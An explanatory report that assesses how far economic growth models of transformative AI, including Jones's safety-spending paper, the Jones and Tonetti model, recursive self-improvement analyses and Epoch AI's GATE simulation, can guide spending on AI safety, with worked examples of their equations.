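# How reliable are economic growth models of transformative AI as a guide to spending on AI safety?

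## What the models are asked to do

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (March 2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones concluded that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe can be justified. This held in most of the cases he tried, even when he gave no weight to the welfare of future generations.

One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to a Stanford profile of the work (Gilson 2026). The world spent a little over $100 million on the problem in 2024, according to an estimate in DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a New York Times piece that brought the claim to a wide public. "Most of the cases" means 65 percent of 10 million simulations, and in another 33 percent the best amount to spend was zero. Jones wrote the paper before he went on leave from Stanford to work at the AI company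 Anthropic, as the economics newsletter Platypus Economics points out.

A small branch of economics studies transformative AI, meaning AI able to do most or all economically valuable work, with effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. Its economists write equations for how an economy produces things, change them so that machines can do what people do now, and work out what follows for output, wages and, in a few papers, human survival. In some of these models, growth becomes explosive, which usually means that world output grows about 30 percent a year or more and doubles in less than three years. By comparison, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) reports that US growth has held at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, a rate at which an economy doubles in 35 years.

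Whether advice on safety spending can be more reliable than the growth forecast behind it depends on how the advice is derived from the forecast.

### From AI capability to a budget

The full argument has five steps:

1. A level of AI capability, and of the computing power behind it, leads to a path for economic output.
2. That path determines how well off people will be, and so how much their future is worth.
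3. AI brings with it some probability of ending that future.
4. Spending on safety lowers the probability by some amount.
5. The right budget is the one at which another dollar for safety buys as much expected future as the dollar is worth in consumption today.

Suppose the future is worth 100 years of present income, the risk is 2 percent, and a safety programme would remove a quarter of that risk. This cuts the risk by half a percentage point, so the programme is worth funding if it costs less than half a year's income. If faster growth doubles the value of the future, the break-even cost doubles to a full year's income. If the future keeps its original value but the programme removes only a fortieth of the risk, the break-even cost falls to about 18 days' income. Growth affects one of the factors being multiplied, and that factor may not be the most uncertain.

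Hardly any model covers all five steps. In its literature review, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) separates work on how AI changes growth from work that makes risk part of the growth decision. The growth models mostly deal with step 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), for instance, model the automation of tasks, including the production of ideas, to project how income will change over the next centuries and how it will be divided between workers and the owners of capital.

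Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, come closer to a safety budget. They model an economy in which software can replace human thinking, argue that output could then grow about as fast as computing power, and compare human welfare with and without such AI. They ask what probability of extinction a planner acting for everyone would accept in return for the growth, and what the planner would pay to reduce that probability to zero. But the growth rates are inputs they chose, ranging from 5 to 40 percent a year, with the historical growth of computing power as a guide. The amount the planner would pay for complete safety is also not enough to set a budget, because that requires knowing how much safety a given sum buys.

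*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) connects technology, risk and spending in one theory. Richer societies are willing to give up more for safety, so growth can lower risk as well as raise it. However, the paper models technological growth in general, not the effect of a given level of AI on an economy.

Jones's spending paper starts near the end of the chain. He takes the path of income as given, values the future using US regulators' figure for the value of a life, leaves out any gains from AI, and solves for the best budget. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) covers steps 3 and 4 and has no GDP path. In Gan's model, an AI laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and research that makes it safer. Gan reports the risk and the services customers lose separately, without converting one into the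 other, and notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

Anyone who wants a safety budget that reflects a particular growth forecast has to combine the growth forecast from one paper, the value of the future from another, and someone's judgement about the effect of safety spending.

### The terms, with small numbers

The same few concepts appear in nearly all of these papers. The arithmetic in the examples below is illustrative and does not come from any paper unless one is named.

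A production function is an equation that turns inputs such as labour, machines and computing power into output. For example, a bakery's output might be the square root of (ovens × bakers). Four ovens and four bakers then make 4 units of bread. Quadrupling the ovens to sixteen only doubles output to 8, because the same four bakers are too few to work the extra ovens fully.

How badly the shortage of bakers hurts depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. Suppose that output needs a machine task M and a human task H in equal measure, and that both start at 1. A standard formula is

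Y = [½M^r + ½H^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Suppose machines become 100 times better at their task while people stay the same. With σ at 0.5, output rises from 1 to 1.98, and further improvement in the machines can never raise it above 2. With σ at 1 (where the formula becomes the square root of M times H), output rises to 10. With σ at 2, it rises to about 30. When σ is below 1, the scarce task limits output, and economists call it a weak link or bottleneck. Jones's 2026 essay gives the example of a desktop computer, which today holds 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s. Its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because someone must still decide what to compute.

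Most growth economists trace long-run growth to new ideas, because everybody can use an idea at once, unlike an oven. A baking method that raises output by 1 percent costs the same to discover whether one bakery uses it or a million do. If 100 researchers raise productivity by 2 percent a year, 200 might raise it by 4 percent, or by less if good ideas get harder to find. But the number of human researchers grows slowly. The point of the AI growth models, as Platypus Economics' *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* puts it, is that the economy could be on a path to a new kind of growth if ideas come from machines instead of inventors.

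To get from income to the value of the future, economists use a utility function, which converts consumption into well-being. Its curvature, written γ here (some papers use θ), sets how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The usual form is

u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ),

which becomes the logarithm of c when γ is 1. Under log utility, going from 1 unit of consumption to 2 adds 0.69 to well-being, and going from 50 to 100 adds the same 0.69. With γ at 2 the first doubling adds 0.5 and the later one only 0.01, and no fortune, however large, lifts the total above 1. For any γ above 1 there is such a ceiling, at 1/(γ − 1).

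The ceiling matters a great deal when a model includes the risk of extinction. In an earlier model by Jones, as described by the Stanford institute SIEPR, people with log utility would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone in exchange for a 50-fold increase in consumption. If the ceiling is low enough, no increase in consumption could make up for such a risk.

Discounting gives less weight to benefits that arrive later. Pure time preference, written ρ, is the part of the discount rate due to impatience alone. A unit of well-being a century from now counts for 0.37 of a unit today if ρ is 1 percent a year, and 0.05 if ρ is 3 percent. Future money is discounted further because a richer person gains less from an extra dollar. If consumption grows 2 percent a year and γ is 2, this adds about 4 percentage points to the yearly rate.

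The value of a statistical life is the amount people give up for small cuts in their risk of death, per expected life saved. Platypus Economics explains it with 100,000 people who each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. On average this saves one life for $10 million, which is about the value that US agencies use. The newsletter then applies the measure to airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save some 5,000 lives. That is $1.2 million per life, well below the $10 million value. Jones applies the same $10 million to a 1 percent risk of death and finds that each person would pay $100,000 to avoid it, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. The method is the same in both cases, but economists designed the measure for small, individual risks, which are very different from extinction.

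The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. A risk of 1 percent a year becomes one in three over 40 years. A "1 percent risk" is therefore ambiguous unless the period is stated. Jones's spending paper uses a one-time risk of 1 percent, while the 50-fold bet carries a 1 percent risk every year. Some models also let the hazard depend on something else in the economy through a damage function, an equation that links a cause to the harm it does. In one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so growth itself increases the danger.

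### What "reliable" can mean here

Nobody has observed transformative AI, so these models cannot be scored against outcomes the way weather forecasts are. People who call a model reliable or unreliable may mean any of four things.

One requirement is internal correctness, which means that the conclusions follow from the equations and the arithmetic is right. This is the easiest property to check, and it is still worth checking. Growiec and Prettner write that with γ at 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent a year, a planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than about 0.0028 percent. Their table gives the probability as 0.0028, or 0.28 percent, which is a hundred times higher. The slip does not damage their argument, but a reader who copied the sentence would repeat the error.

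Failure to reproduce a century and a half of roughly steady US growth counts against a model, but success is harder to interpret, because very different futures are consistent with the same history. Jones and Tonetti get three such futures from a single model. If machines eventually do every task, income becomes infinite in about two centuries and labour's share of it falls to zero. If people keep a fixed set of tasks for ever, growth slows in the long run and capital's share falls to zero. If the human tasks dwindle but never run out, capital keeps a share of around a third. Past growth cannot settle which of these will happen, because the outcome depends on tasks that nobody has automated yet.

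That is a case of structural uncertainty, which is doubt about which equations are right rather than about the numbers that go into them. The distinction matters for a third sense of reliability, stability, which is whether the answer holds under other reasonable assumptions. Modellers usually test stability by varying the numbers. Jones calibrated his model by choosing its numbers from outside evidence and judgement, then varied several of them widely, with the extinction risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. But all 10 million of his simulations use the same equations, so the 65 percent is a share of those runs and not the probability that the advice is right.

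Changing a model's equations can lead to conclusions that varying its numbers would not reveal. Gan distinguishes danger that accumulates with each month a powerful model is in use from danger that comes with each step up in capability. Slowing development doesn't change the total risk if only the steps are dangerous, but it adds to the risk if time in use is dangerous, unless safety researchers make good use of the extra months. An earlier draft of *Existential Risk and Growth* similarly criticizes previous work on catastrophes for assuming that risk stays constant as the economy grows. The draft calls this a "knife-edge assumption", since it is true only if scale has exactly no effect on risk.

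The distinction between changing a model's numbers and changing its equations is not always clear. Raising the curvature parameter, γ, above 1 puts a ceiling on utility that was previously unbounded. In Growiec and Prettner's table, with the same growth and discount rates as before, the tolerable risk falls from 45 percent when γ is 1 to 0.28 percent when γ is 1.5. A model this sensitive to γ is not a stable guide to how much risk to accept.

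The fourth sense of reliability is fitness for the decision, and an imprecise estimate may still be good enough for some decisions. Jones told Gilson that he could not give the exact right amount to spend, only that it was far more than present spending. That claim is weaker than "1 percent of GDP" and much easier to support, since even a hundredth of $310 billion is about thirty times the 2024 estimate of world spending. The margin doesn't help in the one-third of Jones's simulations where the right amount is zero, either because the risk is tiny or because money does little to reduce it. Nor does it help in deciding between safety research and some other use of the same funds.

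Whether a model suits a decision also depends on which parts of the model the decision uses. Jones's safety budget is based on the value regulators place on a life today, so a growth forecast could be wrong by a factor of ten without affecting it. An error in the estimate of how much risk a dollar of safety spending removes would change the budget directly.

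## Theory: why the assumed structure decides whether growth explodes

Economists who model AI's effect on growth reach very different results. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that within six years reaches a singularity, the point at which a model's quantities become infinite. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl write that economists are far from a consensus on the question.

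Much of the gap comes from how the models are structured. Some add up cost savings on the tasks people do now. Others assume that every task is essential, that machines can build more machines, or that AI speeds up the search for ideas. The conditions under which growth accelerates differ for each structure.

### Adding up cost savings

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) calculates the productivity gain from AI by multiplying the affected tasks' share of the economy by the average cost saving on them. As a hypothetical example, if AI affected tasks worth 5 percent of GDP and made them 15 percent cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.75 percent.

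Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put Acemoglu's result at less than 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year, or less than 1 percent over ten years. GDP would rise a little more than productivity, because a more productive economy also builds more machines. Dividing the productivity gain by labour's share of income, about 0.65, gives a ten-year GDP gain of roughly 1.5 percent at most (our calculation).

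Nothing in this formula makes growth accelerate. A cost saving cannot exceed 100 percent, so the gain cannot exceed the affected tasks' share of GDP, and there is no term for inventions that make later inventions easier. Growth would speed up only if AI reached more new tasks each year than the year before, which the modeller would have to assume because the formula does not generate it. The inputs still affect the size of the gain. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, at least seven times his estimate. That would be a large gain over a decade, but far from explosive growth.

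### Essential tasks

A sum of savings works well for small changes. For large ones, the result depends on σ, as in the earlier example of two equally weighted tasks, one of them made 100 times more productive. At σ = 0.5 the exponent r is −1, so output is

Y = 1/(½ × 1/100 + ½ × 1) = 1/0.505 = 1.98.

Improving the first task further can remove only 0.005 from the denominator, which is why the ceiling is 2. The table gives the result for other values, and for a case where the first task's workers, half of the total, move to the second. All entries were calculated for this report and are multiples of initial output.

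| σ | First task 100 times more productive | First task improved without limit | Improved without limit, and its workers move to the second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | unlimited | unlimited |
| Perfect substitutes | 50.5 | unlimited | unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti give a general formula for this. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would add about 2 percent to output at σ = 0.5. Cognitive work that could be done remotely might be a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, infinite productivity in all of that work would add 19 percent (the figure in the draft is 18).

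The 19 percent gain assumes that nothing else changed, but people whose cognitive jobs disappeared would look for other jobs. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be 48 percent, with no extra machines (this report's calculation). Assuming they could all retrain this well is optimistic, but it is pessimistic to ignore the movement of workers altogether.

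Much of this work builds on the model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, 2019). In the model, machines take over tasks one after another, and people concentrate on the tasks that are left. Every task is essential, so the remaining human tasks limit output. Halving the share of tasks that need people raises this limit by a factor of 2^(1/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At σ = 0.5, the factor is 4. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, the limit grows at a rate of x/(1 − σ).

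If x is constant, automation produces steady growth, however impressive each new machine seems. If x rises, growth accelerates. If some tasks are never automated, x eventually falls to zero, and growth slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, in which activities that improve slowly take up a growing share of total spending. In the 2019 model, explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

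### Machines that build machines

If machines can do every task, labour no longer limits output, and output is proportional to the stock of machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, treat this as a distinct case because machines can then replicate themselves, and they report dramatic effects from automating production alone.

Extra machines then never run short of people to work them, and the growth rate becomes

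growth = (share of output invested × yearly output per unit of machines) − depreciation.

Jones and Tonetti's starting values are an investment rate of 20 percent, depreciation of 5 percent a year and machines worth 2.5 years of output. With these values, the formula gives growth of only 3 percent a year (calculated for this report). To reach 30 percent, the economy would have to invest 88 percent of its output, or its machines would have to become more than four times as productive. Robots that could build copies of themselves in a few months would easily be productive enough, but machines like today's would not.

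Accumulating capital alone thus gives steady growth, which may be fast or slow. Growth keeps accelerating only if the machines also keep improving. In Jones and Tonetti's case of full automation they do, because new ideas raise the productivity of capital.

### Research that speeds up research

Research improves the machines, and AI can do research. This leads to acceleration if the research force grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

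Suppose that each doubling of AI software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and that the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research effort as the one before, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and infinitely many doublings occur in the model by the end of the fourth year. If each needs three times as much effort, the second takes 18 months and each later doubling takes longer still.

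Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state the condition with elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another. With human researchers and chips held constant, acceleration sustains itself if a 1 percent rise in the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the yearly improvement in that efficiency by more than 1 percent. Two feedback loops contribute. In the first, existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier or harder, and in industries from farming to semiconductors this effect alone falls well short of the threshold. In the second, which AI adds, better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and growth accelerates if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1.

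Davidson and colleagues extend the argument to several research sectors. Advances in software help researchers design chips, better chips help software researchers, and higher output pays for more research in both. They arrange these effects in a matrix, and growth in the model is explosive if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, a measure of the combined feedback, is above 1.

Feedback between software and hardware can make growth explode even when neither sector could sustain acceleration alone. Suppose a 1 percent advance in either sector raises later progress in that sector by 0.6 percent and in the other by 0.5 percent. The feedback within each sector is too weak to sustain acceleration because 0.6 is less than 1. Adding the feedback between sectors brings the total to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and growth explodes. If the effect between sectors were 0.3 percent, the total would be 0.9 and growth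 would not explode.

In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, which is based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating only 5 percent of other sectors is enough to produce the six-year singularity. The result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough. A study could therefore miss an explosion if it covered only the software industry, or if it covered the whole economy but left out research.

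### Weak links with a research loop

Jones and Tonetti include essential tasks, accumulation and research in the same model. Society spends part of its output on research, ideas improve both machines and people, and improvement in the machines leads firms to automate more tasks. Their threshold applies to the middle case, in which the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it:

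Φ = λ/(1 − φ) × [θ_L + θ_K × s/(1 − s)].

The first factor, set at one third, is the return to research effort after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The two θ terms measure how strongly ideas improve people and machines. Capital's long-run share of income is s, and dividing by 1 − s accounts for the extra machines that extra output pays for. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at Φn/(1 − Φ) if Φ is below 1, where n is population growth.

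They estimate Φ from the history of two parts of the US economy. Data from the private business sector give a Φ of 0.95. Growth then rises toward 19 percent a year, but so slowly that it reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. If every machine improves as fast as those in the computer industry have, Φ is 2.06. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. They call the numbers in the March 2026 draft preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, puts growth in 2040 at 13 percent in the fastest scenario, so the projection may have changed since the draft.

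A Φ of 0.95 is close to the threshold for explosive growth. Φ depends on a parameter μ, which controls how steeply the machines' advantage falls from the easiest tasks to the hardest. The draft lists μ as 3.46, but by this report's calculation that value gives a Φ of 1.13, which is on the explosive side. The same calculation gives the reported 0.95 when μ is 3.93, which the draft lists as the value of a neighbouring parameter, so the two labels are probably swapped.

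The choice of σ has a similar effect. Jones and Tonetti provide an approximation for Φ that uses the current automation rate, which they put at 1.7 percent of remaining human tasks a year. With their other numbers unchanged, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the approximate Φ from just under 1 to 1.3. The tipping point is at a σ of about 0.32 (also calculated here). No measurement of σ is precise enough to show whether it is above or below that value.

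For anyone setting a budget now, how fast growth accelerates is more useful to know than whether it eventually explodes, because even a model that predicts an explosion may put it beyond this century. In a simplified version of the model, the explosion is 1/((Φ − 1) × g) years away, where g is the present growth rate. With Φ at 1.3 and growth at 2 percent, that is 167 years. With the computer industry's numbers it is about 22 years, though the full simulation puts it nearer 40. Jones and Tonetti find that in their business-sector calibration, the paths with full, partial and near-complete automation are indistinguishable for 75 years.

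### How strong the research loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues attempt a rough estimate for AI research, leaving out the economic loops. They multiply the return to research by the effect of AI capability on research effort and by the effect of better algorithms on capability.

They set the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from benchmark results, and put the third number at about 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

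The evidence on that is thin. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that a model from later in that period made them four times as productive, while estimates of the productivity gain at the start of the period were not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening.

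By this report's calculation, the survey result would have had to be about twelvefold to reach the threshold. The conclusion is less robust to changes in the first number. The fastest estimate of algorithmic progress that the paper lists is tenfold a year. Replacing threefold with tenfold, and changing nothing else, lowers the required gain from 15 percent a point to about 7 percent, and the loop passes the test. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher.

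In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating AI progress as one quantity. The paper's model separates efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of computing power does on tasks that AI can perform, from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. Many copies of a weak AI may not add up to one outstanding researcher, just as many first-year students do not.

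Research output is limited by whichever advances more slowly, the share of tasks AI can do or the supply of chips. In a laboratory with 100 human researchers and a σ of 0.5, if AI can do half of the research tasks, even unlimited chips cannot raise output above that of 400 people. If AI can do nearly everything but the chips supply the work of only 100 researchers, the limit is the output of 200 people. These numbers are illustrative and use Tadepalli's formulas.

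An explosion therefore requires two returns to exceed 1. The return to efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. The return to capability is the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks, divided by (1 − σ) times the growth rate of research inputs. Tadepalli estimates the return to efficiency at 1.07 (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and the return to capability at 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). Both exceed 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Tadepalli warns that this percentage is not the probability of an explosion, because the draws only span the published evidence. The return to efficiency is the lower of the two in 80 percent of the draws, and uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in the outcome.

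The two papers are more compatible than their headline results suggest. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop sustains itself at the strength it has had since coding agents appeared, while Tadepalli asks whether it would do so in the long run, as AI takes on nearly all the research. A loop that falls short now could still sustain itself later. Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the chips that laboratories need for experiments and for training new models, and a shortage of those could stop an explosion that the model allows.

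### Whether the bottlenecks will give way

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the divide between the two camps largely to weak links. History supports those who expect bottlenecks to last. Computers have become vastly more powerful, yet their share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3 percent in 2000 to 3.0 percent. A good's share of income falls in this way when it becomes abundant but its complements do not.

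Jones and Tonetti also estimate that the private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth since 1950 if firms had stopped automating new tasks that year while existing machines kept improving. Better machines helped mainly because firms kept using them for new tasks. Some of the remaining tasks look hard to automate, and Jones and Tonetti mention rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Jones argues in his 2026 essay that growth accelerates only after the vast majority of such tasks have been automated, which delays the large gains.

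Critics usually accept the bottlenecks but dispute how long they will last. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti are willing to consider, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's model lends this some support, because the feedback between ideas and automation eventually overcomes the bottlenecks unless they assume that certain tasks will always need people.

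Tadepalli answers another objection, that growth cannot explode until AI has automated the last human task. In his model, AI never does all of the research, but progress can still accelerate if the human share shrinks fast enough. At his central estimates, the capability condition holds even when σ is zero, meaning that tasks cannot substitute for one another at all. The return to capability is then 1.35 (calculated for this report).

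σ matters much more in Jones and Tonetti's model than in Tadepalli's because the automation rates differ. In both models, this rate is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti put it at 1.7 percent for American business and 4 percent for the computer-industry scenario. Tadepalli's central numbers imply nearly 70 percent for AI research, from better software alone (calculated for this report). Weak links dominate at 1.7 percent but hardly matter at nearly 70 percent.

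Neither rate was observed directly. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them over the decades. If the true rate were half the tool's estimate, their approximate Φ would fall from about 1 to below 0.6. Tadepalli starts from the length of the software and research tasks that AI can complete, and assumes that the rest of AI research follows the same distribution of lengths. That assumption probably overstates what AI can do, because work that is hard to specify or check is also hard to include in a test.

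A rate of 70 percent in AI research is also weak evidence about the rate in other sectors, such as kindergartens. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones doing so, for instance if practical work depends on data that better algorithms cannot replace. Even within AI research, acceleration can be temporary. If two steps of training a model cost the same and AI makes one of them nearly free, the total cost falls by about half and then stops falling until AI improves the other step too.

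Bottlenecks outside the laboratory also matter. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and investment in chips cannot grow faster than the economy indefinitely. Those who expect an explosion can answer that a narrow system might discover how to learn from much less data, and so turn narrow progress into broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible, but nobody has measured how likely it is.

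Most of these models therefore allow a long period of rapid AI progress with modest GDP growth, but such a period would not be safe. Jones points out that weak links may bring the dangers of AI forward while delaying its benefits. An economy needs nearly all of its links to be strong before it grows much faster, but an attacker with an AI that excels at software needs to break only one, such as the financial system or the security of a virology laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues add that sudden gains in capability leave less time to put safeguards in place, whether or not output has started to accelerate.

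## Simulations: what the large models project and what they leave out

Most of the models above isolate one mechanism, such as weak links or the research loop. A few larger simulations combine several mechanisms, assign a value to every parameter and produce projections with dates. The most ambitious are integrated assessment models, which join a model of a technology or physical process to a model of the economy.

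The models' growth projections differ widely. With its default settings, a model from Epoch AI projects world growth of about 23 percent in 2027. A model from Anthropic projects US growth of 2.4 to 15.4 percent in 2030, depending on the scenario. In a climate model with AI added, growth per person is at most about 4.1 percent in 2100.

### GATE: from chips to output

Epoch AI released GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in March 2025, with a website where anyone can change the settings. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), by Ege Erdil and colleagues, describes a loop in which spending on AI buys computing power, which lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more spending on AI.

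The model tracks effective compute, which is the number of calculations chips perform, scaled up for improvements in algorithms. Spending on chips, or on research into chips and algorithms, increases it. A better algorithm helps every chip already in use, while a better chip design helps only chips built afterwards. Both kinds of research have diminishing returns. At the default settings, doubling the budget for chip research speeds up progress in chips by only 10 percent, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency slows later progress in algorithms by a fifth (both calculated for this report).

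Expanding the world's stock of chips quickly costs extra, because chip factories take about two years to build. Adding 10 percent to the stock in a year costs about 1.3 times the normal price per chip, and doubling it costs ten times the normal price (this report's calculation from the paper's cost equation). Doubling the stock of ordinary machines and buildings costs only 1.5 times the normal price. About 30 percent of chips wear out each year. The heat that computers give off sets a distant upper limit on computing.

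A second equation converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do. The share starts at 10 percent and stays there until a training run uses about 10^30.5 calculations. From there, each tenfold increase automates roughly another 15 percent of all tasks (calculated for this report). The share reaches 100 percent at 10^36.5 calculations, about 60 billion times as many as the largest run used at the start of 2025. Erdil and colleagues took the 10^36.5 figure from a 2020 estimate by Ajeya Cotra, who used the human brain and evolution as reference points.

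That threshold is about 70,000 times the largest training run of early 2025. An AI that works for longer on each problem needs less training, and under GATE's default settings the extra working time is equivalent to a 300-fold increase in training. That leaves a gap of about 230-fold (also calculated here), which huge spending on chips closes in the first few years of the simulation.

Running the AI takes computing power too. GATE counts "digital workers" by dividing the compute assigned to a task by the compute needed to do it. The hardest task needs a billion times as much compute as the easiest.

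In GATE's growth module, people and digital workers perform tasks, which combine with machines and buildings to produce output. Digital workers are perfect substitutes for people at any task AI can do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so bottlenecks are weaker than at the 0.3 Jones and Tonetti prefer. People whose tasks AI takes over move immediately to the remaining tasks. Technology outside AI does not improve, so growth comes from adding digital workers and capital, and the model leaves out the loop in which AI speeds up research in general.

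In GATE, an imaginary planner, rather than firms and investors, divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and software research, and divides compute between training new AI and running existing AI. The planner has perfect foresight, and so knows exactly how much compute full automation will take and what it will be worth. The planner discounts future well-being by 5 percent a year, and γ is 1.45. A program searches for the best plan by starting with a trial plan covering 160 years and repeatedly adjusting it to raise total well-being. It reports only the first 80 years.

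### The default results and what moves them

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that at the model's default settings, the planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, almost a quarter of world output. World growth reaches 23 percent in 2027. Growth can exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, but it reaches the explosive rate of 30 percent only when AI has automated 50 to 70 percent.

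Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on the model, call the 2027 figure extremely unlikely. The investment figure was already far from reality when they wrote, since even OpenAI's famously large Stargate project was a $500 billion plan. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, puts growth over the whole period of automation at 2 to 20 times its historical average of about 3 percent, or roughly 6 to 60 percent a year.

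The earlier formula for essential tasks helps to explain why so little automation produces so much growth. When AI goes from doing 10 percent of tasks to 30 percent, the human share falls from 90 to 70 percent. At GATE's elasticity, this raises the limit on output by about 50 percent, even with no extra machines or buildings. If the change happens over two years, the limit rises 23 percent a year. At an elasticity of 0.3, which means stronger bottlenecks, it would rise 12 percent a year (all calculated for this report). That is still far above normal growth because automation is so fast.

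Epoch AI built three optional additions to make the results less extreme:

- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, and so invest less in it.
- Investors are unsure how much of the economy AI will ever automate.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

With all three additions included, growth is 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation. The research addition alone barely changes the planner's initial spending, but adding a 50 percent chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks cuts it from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. Doubt about how far automation will go therefore affects investment much more in these simulations than the usual economic argument that research is underfunded.

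GATE has more than forty parameters, few of which have much data behind them. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried out the GATE website on their podcast and found the results quite sensitive to the range of compute over which automation happens. GATE expresses this range as a fraction of the distance from the largest training run to full automation. Lowering the fraction from 55 to 40 percent, the lowest recommended value, delayed the surge in growth from 2027 to 2028. When Benzell chose the most pessimistic settings the website allowed, growth still reached 10 percent in 2030.

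That last result is weak evidence of robustness because the permitted settings all assume that enough computing power will eventually automate every task. A user can delay the takeoff but cannot easily model a world without one.

Epoch AI says in the model's documentation that the projections are not its own forecasts and that the quantitative ones are "uncertain and unreliable". The search for the best plan can also go wrong, so Epoch AI recommends changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result holds. The technical paper is inconsistent about some default values. It gives the maximum improvement in software efficiency as 10,000-fold in one place and 100,000-fold in another.

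### Objections to GATE

Benzell and Fradkin put the odds of growth above 20 percent in 2027 at about one in a thousand, both before and after they discussed the paper. Growth that fast requires a similar average gain across the whole world economy, including people who mine by hand or clean houses. Benzell argues that even if AI could do all remote work tomorrow, and that were a quarter of all work, businesses would have to automate all of it to reach that rate, because robots could not take over much physical work by 2027. Both economists consider very powerful AI likely, but they doubt that output would respond so soon.

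They also object that the curve linking compute to automation has little justification. Even with enough compute, researchers may lack the algorithms needed for automation, and finding them could take a long time.

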